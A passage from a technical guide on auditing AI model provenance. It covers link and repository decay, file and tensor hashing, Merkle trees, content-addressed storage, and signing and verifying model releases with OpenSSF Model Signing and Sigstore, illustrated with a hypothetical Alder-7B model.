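Sometimes the organisation that runs the resolver neglects it. The library cooperative OCLC launched purl.org, the best-known PURL server, in 1995. By 2016 owners had been unable to edit their PURLs for several months. Existing links continued to redirect, so a link checker would have reported no errors, but anyone who moved a file during that time could not update its PURL. In September 2016 OCLC announced that the Internet Archive would take over the service. The Archive built new software and restored editing. The service survived because another organisation was willing to adopt it, which the owner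 of a small resolver can't count on.

Repositories have the same weakness on a larger scale. Macgregor and Davidson combined three registries, including a snapshot from 2006, into a list of 3,751 European repositories. In June 2025, they found that 824 (22%) of the repositories' addresses were dead and that 1,643 (44%) of the machine interfaces, which let other software collect the repositories' records, were dead too.

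Macgregor and Davidson tested the addresses with a script, so up to 73 of the 824 repositories they found dead could be false alarms of the kind described above. For the other 751, the domain name no longer existed, which blocking can't explain. Even if all 73 were false alarms, 20% of the repositories had disappeared from their addresses. The same calculation for the machine interfaces gives 37%.

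Some of the content is still available. Macgregor and Davidson describe "zombie" repositories, which reappear at a new address, often with new software, while most of their old links stay broken. In 148 cases the repository's home page redirected visitors but its machine interface no longer worked. An auditor's script would find nothing at such a repository, even though a person visiting it would notice little change. The study also counts addresses rather than DOIs, and a DOI will still work after a move if the repository updates it.

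New publications continue to cite dead addresses. Macgregor and Davidson searched a large collection of research papers and found 12,040 that referred to content in dead repositories. They could compare dates for 10,375 papers, and 2,801 of these cited content that was already gone when the paper came out. Their article reports this share as 37%, but the counts give 27%. They suspect that researchers copy references from their own files without rechecking the links. An auditor who copies the sources of Alder-7B's training data from last year's report can make the same mistake.

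### Objects that nobody preserved

If a host loses the only copy of an object, the object's identifier can no longer lead to it. Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, looked for archived copies of 7,438,037 works with DOIs. He found 58% in at least one archive and found no archived copy of 28%. He excluded the remaining 14% because they were too recent, weren't journal articles or lacked usable dates. Without them, the share with no archived copy was 32%.

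The true share is probably lower, because Eve searched only some archives and didn't include universities' own repositories. He also found that about a third of Crossref's members, most of them publishers, had no adequate preservation. Most of their DOIs presumably work today, so the failure will become visible only when one of these publishers closes, and by then it may be too late to make a copy.

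An auditor can check in advance whether a model is at risk of becoming unavailable by asking who holds a second copy. The Wayback Machine may have saved Alder-7B's model card, but probably not the 14 GB of weights. If the only copy of the weights is on Hugging Face, either the developer or Hugging Face could make them unavailable. An auditor whose findings may be challenged years later should keep a copy of the tested weights, if the licence allows it, or arrange for an archive to do so.

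### How losses add up along a chain

An investigation that needs several links is more likely to fail than any one of those links. Suppose the stranger had declared WillowMed's parent, and an auditor wants to trace the model back to its sources. The auditor would need five records: WillowMed, Alder-Clinic, the clinic's questions and answers, Alder-7B and Grove. If each link works with probability 0.97, Crossref's rate in a visible browser, the chance that all five work is 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%. At 0.941, Briney's rate for ordinary URLs, it is 74%.

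Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links fail independently, but links on the same host often fail together. If a repository's domain disappears, for example, every link to it breaks. If all five records were on one host and could only fail together, there would be a 97% chance that all five links work and a 3% chance that none do. Real cases fall somewhere between this and full independence. Putting the records on different hosts makes it more likely that at least one link is broken, but much less likely that all of them are.

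A second copy of each record on an independent host helps far more. The auditor then loses a record only if both copies fail, which happens with probability 0.03² = 0.0009 at Crossref's rate.

| Chance that a link works | All five records available, one copy each | All five records available, two independent copies each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.941 | 74% | 98.3% |

These figures cover only whether a page loads, so the chance of getting five correct records is lower. The second copy should be with a different organisation, and the original record should give both addresses, because a reader who finds a dead link has no other way to learn about the second copy. It also helps if each record names all of the model's known ancestors, not just its parent. If Alder-Clinic's record names Grove as well as Alder-7B, the auditor can still find the dataset when the link to Alder-7B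 is dead.

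## Fixing the exact files with hashes and content addresses

The files behind a link to Alder-7B can change after an auditor tests them, even if the link still works. To check whether they have changed, the auditor hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes recorded at the time of the test. Some storage systems use a file's hash as its address, so anyone who fetches the file can check it against that address.

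### What a hash function has to prevent

Two properties make a hash useful as evidence. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can construct a different file with the same hash as a given file. Collision resistance means that nobody can construct any two different files with the same hash, even if they choose both.

Second-preimage resistance protects users from a stranger who wants to pass off another model as Alder-7B. If Alder-7B's developer has published an honest hash, the stranger has to find a way to make the other model match that particular value. Collision resistance also protects users from a dishonest developer, who could otherwise prepare a harmless and a harmful model with the same hash, send the harmless one to the auditor and ship the harmful one.

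Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because any matching pair counts. Similarly, in a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, but it takes 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. For an n-bit hash, brute force needs about 2ⁿ attempts to match a given value but only about 2^(n/2) to find any matching pair.

SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, so finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the rate of the whole Bitcoin network in 2025, that would take about 10 billion years. Researchers have produced collisions only for weakened versions of SHA-256 that skip about half of its steps. Every common programming language supports SHA-256 and many processors have special instructions for it, so it is a sensible default for model files.

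### The weakness in Git commit IDs

Git normally uses an older function, SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes. Finding a collision by brute force would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google found one in about 2⁶³ attempts, roughly 130,000 times fewer, and published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on SHA-1.

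A stranger therefore can't forge a replacement for a commit made in good faith, but a dishonest owner might be able to prepare two versions of a repository with the same commit ID. Git now checks for traces of the known collision attacks, which makes this much harder.

Git LFS (Large File Storage) gives the weights some extra protection. Developers use this extension because Git handles files of several gigabytes badly. It keeps each large file on a separate server and replaces it in the repository with a short text pointer that contains the file's SHA-256 hash. The weights are therefore identified by SHA-256, although the commit ID that fixes the pointer still relies on SHA-1. An auditor who records each file's SHA-256 hash alongside the commit ID no longer depends on SHA-1.

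### How a Merkle tree works

A single hash of a 14 GB file can reveal that something is wrong only after the whole file has arrived, and it doesn't show where the error is. A Merkle tree solves both problems. If all of Alder-7B's weights were in a single 14 GB file, the developer could build one from 64 MB pieces like this:

1. Split the file into 219 pieces. The last piece is only 48 MB.
2. Hash each piece. These 219 hashes are the leaves of the tree.
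3. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair. The last leaf has no partner, so it gets a padding value. This leaves 110 hashes.
4. Repeat until only one hash is left. The number falls from 110 to 55, 28, 14, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. This last hash is the root.

The tree has eight levels above the leaves. Suppose a hospital has the root from a trusted source and downloads one piece from a server it doesn't trust. With the piece, the server sends a proof made up of eight hashes, one from each level below the root. The hospital hashes the piece, joins the result with the neighbouring leaf and hashes the pair, then does the same with the neighbouring hash at each higher level. After eight rounds, the result should match the root. If it doesn't, the hospital only has to download that piece and its proof again. The proof takes 8 × 32 = 256 bytes, compared with 7,008 bytes for a list of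 all 219 leaves.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses Merkle trees to check models on graphics processors (GPUs), because many processors can hash different pieces at the same time. Updates also take little computation. If one of 219 pieces changes, the developer recomputes only its leaf and the eight hashes above it.

The root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash. It also depends on the piece size and padding rule, so a record that gives a root has to state how the developer computed it.

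### Systems that use content addresses

All the systems in this table derive identifiers from content, but they hash different things and leave storage to different people.

| System | What it hashes | Who keeps the bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Git with LFS | Small files, folders and commits (SHA-1); each large file as a whole (SHA-256) | The repository's host, and anyone who has made a full copy |
| Xet | Chunks of files, containers of chunks, and files (BLAKE3) | Hugging Face, for models on its site |
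| IPFS | Blocks of files and the links between them (usually SHA-256) | Any participant who chooses to |
| OCI registries | Each layer of a package and the manifest that lists them (usually SHA-256) | The registry's operator |
| SWHID | Source files, folders, commits, releases and whole repositories (SHA-1) | Nobody is obliged to; Software Heritage archives public source code |

Hugging Face developed Xet because Git LFS stores a whole file again if one byte changes. Alder-7B's weights come in three files of up to 4.9 GB, so a one-byte change could mean storing another 4.9 GB. According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, Xet divides files into chunks of 8 to 128 KB, with a target of 64 KB, and stores each distinct chunk once. Alder-7B's weights would be divided into more than 200,000 chunks.

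Xet's software scans the file and ends a chunk wherever the last few bytes match a certain pattern, so the boundaries depend on the content. If the developer inserts a sentence in the middle of a large Grove file, only the chunks near the insertion change. With fixed-size chunks, the insertion would shift every later boundary relative to the text, and all the later chunks would be new.

*XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft internet specification, requires every compatible program to produce the same chunks and hashes from the same data. These hashes don't match ordinary SHA-256 values because Xet hashes the chunks with a different function, BLAKE3, using a fixed key, and then builds a Merkle tree over them (*Hashing*). Hugging Face repositories also contain LFS pointers with SHA-256 hashes, which auditors can check more easily with standard tools.

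IPFS is a peer-to-peer network with no central host. Its software splits a file into blocks, links them in a structure like a Merkle tree, and uses the root's hash as the file's address. Two people can get different addresses for the same file if they choose different block sizes.

OCI registries distribute container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and developers can package models the same way. The hash of the manifest identifies the whole package. Registries also allow tags such as `latest`, but users can move a tag to another package, so an audit report should give the hash. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) suggests that registries, which tend to store a lot of redundant data, could save space by adopting chunks.

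SWHID is the standard form of the content-based identifiers that Di Cosmo and colleagues recommended for source code. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on 23 April 2025. As ISO/IEC (2025) notes, anyone with a copy of the software can compute its identifier without consulting a registry, so a supplier can use SWHIDs for secret as well as public code. In Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026), Agustín Benito Bethencourt describes a demonstration in which an open-source tool confirms that delivered proprietary software matches the supplier's list of components. SWHID would suit Alder-7B's training code, but the developer would have to keep the weights elsewhere because Software Heritage's archive is for source code.

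### An address does not keep a copy alive

If the last copy of Alder-7B disappears, its hash is still valid, but nobody can use it to recover the weights. On IPFS, participants "pin" the files they want to keep and their software may delete the rest, so a file that nobody pins can vanish from the network. With the other systems, users depend on one host unless somebody has made another copy.

A hash makes surviving copies more useful. If Hugging Face loses Alder-7B and a former employee of the developer has the files on an old disk, anyone with the original hashes can confirm that these are the right files without having to trust the employee.

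### Small changes produce new hashes

Hashes are very good at finding exact copies of files. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) hashed 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million (21%) were exact duplicates (*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*).

But a hash can't measure similarity. If someone splits Alder-7B into four files instead of three, all four have new hashes even though the weights are identical. Converting the model to another file format has the same effect.

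Even saving the model again in the same format can change the hash. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file in the popular safetensors format as a header followed by the weights. The header gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, which is a block of weights such as one matrix. Wang and colleagues point out that the format doesn't preserve the tensors' original order, so two programs can save the same weights in different orders.

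A partial remedy is to hash each tensor separately, in a canonical form that doesn't depend on the packaging:

1. Give each tensor a standard name. *modelDNA*, for example, translates the names that different developers use into common roles such as `attn.q`.
2. Write out its number type, shape and values in a fixed order, and hash the result.
3. Sort the hashes by the tensors' standard names and hash the whole list.

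Suppose Alder-7B has 291 tensors. The list then contains 291 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 9,312 bytes in total, and it stays the same however the developer divides the weights into files. It can also show which parts of a model changed. If the clinic trained an adapter for two matrices in each of 32 layers and merged it into the model, 64 hashes would change and the other 227 would still match. Full fine-tuning might leave no matches.

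A match between large trained tensors is strong evidence that one model's weights were copied from the other's or that both came from the same source. A match between small tensors can be much weaker evidence, because developers often set some tensors to all zeros or all ones before training. If training doesn't change them, they will match in unrelated models.

| Change to Alder-7B | File hashes | Tensor hashes |
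|---|---|---|
| Copy under a new name | All match | All match |
| Different number of weight files | Weight files differ | All match |
| Tensors in a different order | Weight files differ | All match |
| Edited tokeniser | Only the tokeniser file differs | All match |
| Folded adapter | Weight files with changed tensors differ | Only the changed tensors differ |
| 16-bit weights saved as 32-bit | Weight files differ | All differ, unless the canonical form converts both copies to 32 bits |
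| Quantisation to 4 bits | Weight files differ | All quantised tensors differ |

Tensor hashes can't replace file hashes because they don't detect edits to the tokeniser, which affects the model's output but isn't part of the weights. They also stop matching if someone reorders the model's internal units, which moves the numbers around inside the tensors but can leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

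Wang and colleagues compared hashing at four levels in a sample of 1,742 models:

| Unit hashed | Distinct hashes | Share of bytes that were duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| File | 5,683 | 3.8% |
| Layer | 63,878 | 7.5% |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 11.1% |
| Chunk | 221,818,920 | 12.1% |

Tensor hashing detected almost as much duplication as chunk hashing while storing about 490 times fewer hashes. In the model the researchers examined closely, the main difference between the two methods' results came from the embedding tensor, which holds a row of numbers for each piece of text the model can read. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had added rows to this tensor. That would change the hash of the whole tensor, but many chunks inside it still matched.

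Most of the overlap between related models consists of near matches, which exact hashes cannot detect. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,890 models from eight families. Removing identical tensors reduced the total by 11%, from 44.86 TB to 40.11 TB. Storing most of the remaining tensors as differences from similar ones saved another 70.5%. Some of this saving came from ordinary compression, since a program that compressed each tensor separately saved 33%. The rest suggests that the models had far more in common than could be detected by matching hashes.

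Tensor hashes computed with xxHash128 would not be suitable for an audit, because that function was designed for speed and not to resist attackers. An auditor can hash the tensors with SHA-256 instead.

### The cost of hashing large models

Hashing time grows in proportion to file size, but published speeds vary widely. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing an 8.6 GB model on an ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, or 0.33 GB a second at the slowest. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. Wang and colleagues hashed whole files at 6.5 GB a second on a 48-core server, presumably by processing many files at once.

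| Speed | Alder-7B (14 GB) | 100 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | 42 seconds | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s | 5 to 10 seconds | 36 to 72 seconds | 6 to 12 minutes |
| 6.5 GB/s | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 2.6 minutes |

Spoczynski and Melara also say that hashing 100 GB takes "several minutes" on a CPU, which is slower than their estimate for the 10,000 models implies. At either speed, the delay matters little to an auditor who checks a model once, but it matters more to a company that loads large models many times a day and wants to check them each time.

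GPUs can make these repeated checks faster. Gan and Ghodsi timed building Merkle trees on a GPU against ordinary hashing on a CPU. With SHA3, the GPU was up to 269 times faster. With SHA-256, it was only 1.1 to 30 times faster on their main GPU, because the CPU has special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison changes the method as well as the hardware, since the CPU hashed the data in sequence while the GPU used a tree. A CPU with many cores could also use a tree. Their largest model was the 8.6 GB one, so the results may not carry over to models a hundred times larger.

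Spoczynski and Melara say their GPU system cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible if the data can reach the GPU quickly enough. They give the speed of a modern connection between main memory and the GPU as 32 GB a second, so the transfer alone would take about 3 seconds, and reading the model from a disk could take longer. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte could hold only for data already in the GPU's memory.

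Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU also leaves less opportunity for tampering. If the CPU checks a file and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine might change the weights in between. But checking on the GPU requires the developer to publish a hash computed the same way, because a Merkle root of the loaded tensors won't match the SHA-256 hash of the file.

### The auditor's procedure

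1. **Get the expected hashes by a separate route.** Someone who can replace the weights in a repository can probably replace the hashes on the same page. The auditor should get them from somewhere that person doesn't control, such as the developer's own website or a signed release. Who vouches for the hashes is a question for signatures.
2. **Pin the revision.** The auditor should download the files by full commit ID and not from `main`. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, whose files can change and have no version history, so there is no revision to pin. An auditor who receives a model through a bucket should hash it immediately and keep a copy.
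3. **Recompute the hashes.** The auditor should do this on their own machine, for every file that can affect the model's output, including any code.
4. **Compare the full values and the lists of files.** Software should compare all 64 characters. An attacker can match the first eight with about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. A missing or extra file also counts as a mismatch.
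5. **Keep the manifest.** The auditor should store it separately from the model and put its own hash in the audit report. That one value then covers every file on the list.

A manifest for Alder-7B might look like this, with the commit ID and hashes shortened:

```
Release:   alder-lab/Alder-7B, version 1.0
Commit:    8c1f...e07a
Function:  SHA-256

3b9e...41d7   4.9 GB   model-00001-of-00003.safetensors
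a602...9c5f   4.9 GB   model-00002-of-00003.safetensors
71dd...08be   4.2 GB   model-00003-of-00003.safetensors
e4c8...b213   1 KB     config.json
0f57...6a9d   2 MB     tokenizer.json
```

Comparing hashes can also reveal files that should differ but don't. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, required a different hash for every checkpoint in a series. This rule exposed that checkpoints labelled as the standard version of Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-410M, contained the same weights as those of another version, trained on data with the duplicates removed. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so simpler checks would have missed the error.

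A manifest can cover more than the released files. Every checkpoint of *AcroMELD* (Abramov, 2026), a model that finds form fields in PDF files, includes hashes of the data index, code and settings. Abramov also fixed the hash of the final candidate before testing it. Abramov notes that these steps don't make an experiment correct, but they prevent unnoticed mismatches between the reported checkpoint and its registered data and code.

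If a hash doesn't match, the auditor should first download the file again and confirm the commit ID. If the mismatch remains, the auditor should compare tensor hashes. If they all match, the weights are the same, and the auditor can look for the difference in the packaging or the other files. If none match, the model could be a quantised copy of Alder-7B or an unrelated model, and the auditor needs a statistical test of parentage to find out which.

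## Signing a release and checking the signature

A manifest proves little unless users know who produced it. If Alder-7B's developer signs the manifest, a hospital can check that it came from the developer, even if the files arrived through someone else's server.

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025. It works for models of any size and file type (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

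### From files to a signed bundle

For Alder-7B, the developer's software carries out the first four steps and the hospital's software carries out the last:

1. Hash every file in the release, usually with SHA-256.
2. List the file names and hashes in a manifest. OMS writes it as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key.
4. Save the manifest, the signature and whatever is needed to check them, such as a certificate, in one small file called a bundle. The developer publishes it with the model, normally as `model.sig`.
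5. Check the signature on the manifest, then hash the downloaded files and compare the results with the manifest.

A single signature covers the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why this is better than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine the tokeniser from Alder-7B 1.0 with the weights from 1.1, and every signature would still be valid.

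Signing a model adds very little time to hashing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) reports times for both steps on nine open models. Signing always took less than a second, even for the 2.3 TB Llama-3.1-405B, which took 32 minutes to hash.

### Choosing a signing key

OMS lets the developer choose what kind of key to use. The simplest is a long-lived key pair, whose private key may be kept on a hardware device that never releases it. The hospital then has to check that it has the right public key, since a stranger could publish a different one under the developer's name.

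An organisation's certificate reduces this problem. A certificate authority, which can be a public company or the organisation's own security team, confirms in a signed certificate that the key belongs to the developer. A hospital that trusts the authority can check any certificate it issues. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only users whose software checks for revocations.

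Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys altogether:

1. The developer's software creates a temporary key pair.
2. An employee logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which confirms the employee's identity to Sigstore. An automated training system can also log in under an identity of its own.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that identity. It is typically valid for 10 minutes.
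4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public transparency log.
5. The log returns a proof that it has recorded them. The software adds the proof to the bundle and no longer needs the private key.

| | Long-lived key | Organisation's certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must know | The developer's public key | The authority's certificate and the organisation's name | The developer's login identity and login provider |
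| How long a stolen private key is useful | Until users stop trusting it | Until the certificate expires or users learn that it was revoked | About 10 minutes |
| What a thief would go after | The private key | The private key or the authority | The login account |
| Public log entry | No | No | Yes |

### What the transparency log adds

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so a short list of hashes is enough to prove that it contains a signature. In a log with a billion entries, the proof would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The hospital's software can check the proof in the bundle without contacting the log.

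The log also records when it received each signature, so a signature remains verifiable after its certificate expires. The hospital can confirm years later that the developer signed during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

Signature dates also matter when a signing key is stolen. Suppose the developer signs Alder-7B with a long-lived key in January, a thief copies the key on 1 March, and the developer finds out on 20 March. The thief can set a computer's clock back to January and sign a malicious model. Without an independent record of dates, users can't distinguish this signature from the real one, so they have to stop trusting both. If an independent log had recorded when the developer made each signature, users could continue to trust those from before 1 March.

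The log also helps a developer discover that someone else is signing in its name. Sigstore borrowed this idea from Certificate Transparency, which was created for websites after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Website owners can search public logs for certificates they never requested, and Alder-7B's developer can likewise search Sigstore's log for signatures it never made. A rogue insider can still release a model in a company's name but can't remove the evidence, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that this approach stops such releases.

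Red Hat's *rh model signing*, the documentation for one version of the signing software, tells developers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity. Otherwise, a thief who takes over an employee's login account can obtain a new certificate and sign models that pass every check without the developers noticing.

Even after the developer recovers the account, the thief's signature stays in the log and the hospital's software will continue to accept it. The developer therefore has to publish the hashes of the malicious files, and users have to check that list as well as the signature. A signature also remains valid after a developer withdraws an honest release. If the clinic withdraws Alder-Clinic, users still need to check the hashes on the tombstone page.

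### Checking Alder-7B

Suppose the developer signed Alder-7B through Sigstore as `releases@alder-lab.example`, using a Google login. The hospital runs this command, with Google's address as the provider:

```
model_signing verify Alder-7B \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@alder-lab.example" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The software has no default identity, so the hospital must know whose signature to expect. As with published hashes, it should get the identity by a separate route. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives the identity for the Granite models as `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. If the hospital copied the identity from the bundle instead, a stranger's bundle would pass the check, because it contains the stranger's identity.

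| What the hospital downloads | Signature on the manifest | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original release | Valid | All match | Success |
| A copy with one altered weight file | Valid | One differs | Failure |
| A copy without `config.json` | Valid | One is missing | Failure |
| A copy with an added file | Valid | One isn't in the manifest | Failure by default |
| An altered copy with an edited manifest | Invalid | Irrelevant | Failure |
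| A stranger's altered copy, signed by the stranger | Valid, but from the wrong identity | All match the stranger's manifest | Failure |
| Release 1.0, labelled as 1.1 | Valid | All match | Success |

Red Hat tested the software on one of IBM's Granite models with `config.json` deleted. The software reported "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature itself was fine. Version 1.1.0 gives more detail.

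Version 1.1.0 also introduced an option to ignore files that aren't in the manifest, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This is convenient for users who keep notes in the same folder, but risky if the software that runs the model might load an added file. The developer can also leave files out when signing, and the bundle records which ones. The hospital should check that none of these files affects the model's output.

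The stranger's copy fails the check only because the hospital specified the developer's identity. If the hospital had entered the stranger's identity, the copy would have passed. The stranger could also sign an exact copy of Alder-7B, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer made the model.

As the last row of the table shows, a dishonest host could also supply an old release with known flaws, and its signature would still be valid. The format can hold extra information such as a version number, but the software didn't yet support this when OMS was launched. The hospital should therefore compare the hashes in the manifest with those the developer publishes for release 1.1.

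The checking software can also be wrong. Before version 1.0.1, a bug in the command-line tool made it report success even when a check failed. A simple precaution is to alter one byte in a copy of the model and confirm that the tool rejects it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid Sigstore signature on Alder-7B proves that someone with access to the developer's login signed exactly these files no later than the time in the log. A signature made with a long-lived key or an organisation's certificate proves that someone with access to the signing key signed exactly these files, but OMS doesn't log the signature, so there is only the signer's word for the date.

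The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, hackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its product. The company then signed the result with its own key, so customers received malware with a valid signature. The same could happen to a model if someone tampered with it before the developer signed it.

The signature also doesn't show that the developer's statements about the model are true, and the same goes for any attestation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes claims about a model's files, about how it was made, and about its properties, such as a test score. It makes the limit clear by adding "as attested by identity A" to every claim. If a claim turns out to be false, users know whom to hold responsible.

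CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is much too strong. A signature could help a developer show that a harmful file was not its own. But if a harmful file has the developer's signature, a court could use the signature as evidence that the developer released the file.

### The case for signing models everywhere

Meiklejohn and colleagues argued at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 that signing openly available models should become normal. They start with attacks and security failures that have already occurred. Researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. Others had found over a hundred instances of malware on the site, as well as accounts that imitated well-known organisations.

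Meiklejohn and colleagues think such attacks are difficult, if not impossible, to prevent by technical means, because the attacks rely on old problems such as leaked passwords and deception. They propose making tampering easier to detect instead. Developers would sign their models through Sigstore, and model hubs would do this by default when someone uploads a model.

They discuss the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that signing would take too long. Their timings are a good answer to the last objection. They also argue that hubs can add signing without waiting for training software to stabilize.

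The objection about urgency is harder to answer because signing would not stop many of the attacks described. People who upload malware can sign it, and an account that imitates a company can sign under its own name. Signing mainly helps when someone replaces an honest developer's files, for example after breaking into a hub.

Whether signing helps with leaked tokens depends on which account is used to sign. If the hub signs every upload automatically under the uploader's hub account, a thief with access to that account may also get a valid signature. If the developer signs with a separate company account before uploading, the thief needs access to both accounts. Automatic signing is probably still worthwhile, since few developers would sign otherwise and the signature protects the files after the upload. Developers of widely used models should add their own signature.

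### CoSAI's three levels

CoSAI recommends introducing signing in stages, which it calls maturity levels. For the example they would look like this:

| Level | What the producers do | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Basic integrity | The developer signs Alder-7B | Who signed the files, and whether they have changed |
| 2: Linked signatures | The clinic signs Alder-Clinic and refers to the signed release of Alder-7B | Which parent the clinic names, and who signed the parent |
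| 3: Detailed statements and rules | The clinic also signs statements about its data, training and tests | Whether these statements meet the hospital's rules, which software can check automatically |

OMS provides the first level. CoSAI expected later versions of the software to support signed statements about how a model was made.

The higher levels depend on other organisations. If Alder-7B's developer never signed it, the clinic can name the model as a parent but can't link to a signature. The hospital then needs a rule for incomplete chains. It could reject them all, which would exclude most existing models, or accept them with a warning.

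CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, and no later than when they upload it to a hub. If they wait until upload, an insider could change the weights before they are signed. Users should check the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) add in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that developers should check a model before using it to build another one. The clinic should therefore check Alder-7B before fine-tuning it.

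### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. The catalogue puts a "Signed" badge on these models, including a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on the Llama copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original.

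NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from NGC as well, so an attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace both the certificate and the model. Users can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the certificate and investigating any change to the published one.

Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models, has tried automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, recorded the signature in Sigstore's log and displayed the result. Uploaders didn't have to do anything new. The case study doesn't give the number of models in the trial.

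There appears to be no 2026 count of signed models on Hugging Face or across model hubs. The best figures are for 2023, before OMS existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages) and Docker Hub (container images).

| Registry, 2023 | Signed | Valid share of signatures | Signed and valid |
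|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

The Hugging Face figures are for commits, since the site let users sign individual changes rather than whole models. Only 296 of about 2 million commits, or one in 6,800, had a valid signature. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys.

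On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of the failures involved public keys that were expired, missing, revoked or faulty. Some of these signatures were probably valid when the developer made them. The researchers counted a key as expired if it had run out by the time of the study, because they couldn't reliably tell when the developer had used it, a date that a transparency log would have recorded.

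Maven Central's rate is high because it requires signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues attribute Docker Hub's perfect score to its dedicated signing tool, which doesn't let users upload a bad signature. They found no sign that major attacks, including SolarWinds, led developers to sign more often. The study covers only four registries, so it can't prove what caused the differences, but it suggests that hubs influence signing more than warnings to developers do.

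PyPI's later history also supports this. It dropped its old signatures in May 2023, partly because nobody could verify many of them. In November 2024, PyPI (2024) announced support for a new kind of signed statement and said it would reject any whose signature it couldn't verify. A model hub could likewise reject OMS bundles whose signatures it can't verify.

A signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that checking signatures at this stage was still a manual task in 2026. The closest it found to a remedy was a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many machines). The add-on checks a model before a program starts, but only if an administrator has labelled the program for checking. If the hospital's engineers forget the label, the program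 can load an altered copy of Alder-7B without warning.

### Signatures on copies and conversions

An exact copy of Alder-7B can keep its signature when someone uploads it to another hub. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the signature looks the same wherever the copy came from, so it can't show which hub supplied it. If the uploader leaves out `model.sig`, the hospital can get the bundle from the developer and check the copy against it. Practice is still unsettled, and in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* ralphbean asks the signing project how signatures should follow a model between hubs.

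Converting or quantising the model changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer matches. CoSAI says that whoever makes the new version should sign it. The new signature identifies who made it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that it doesn't show that the new version is faithful to the original. Someone could insert a hidden flaw while quantising the model and then sign the result.

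The hospital could test this by quantising the original itself and comparing hashes. To see whether this works in practice, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded enough information to repeat the process reliably. All of them left out details of how the publisher had built the quantisation software, and the GGUF format has no field for these details. Only 19 model cards named the software's release.

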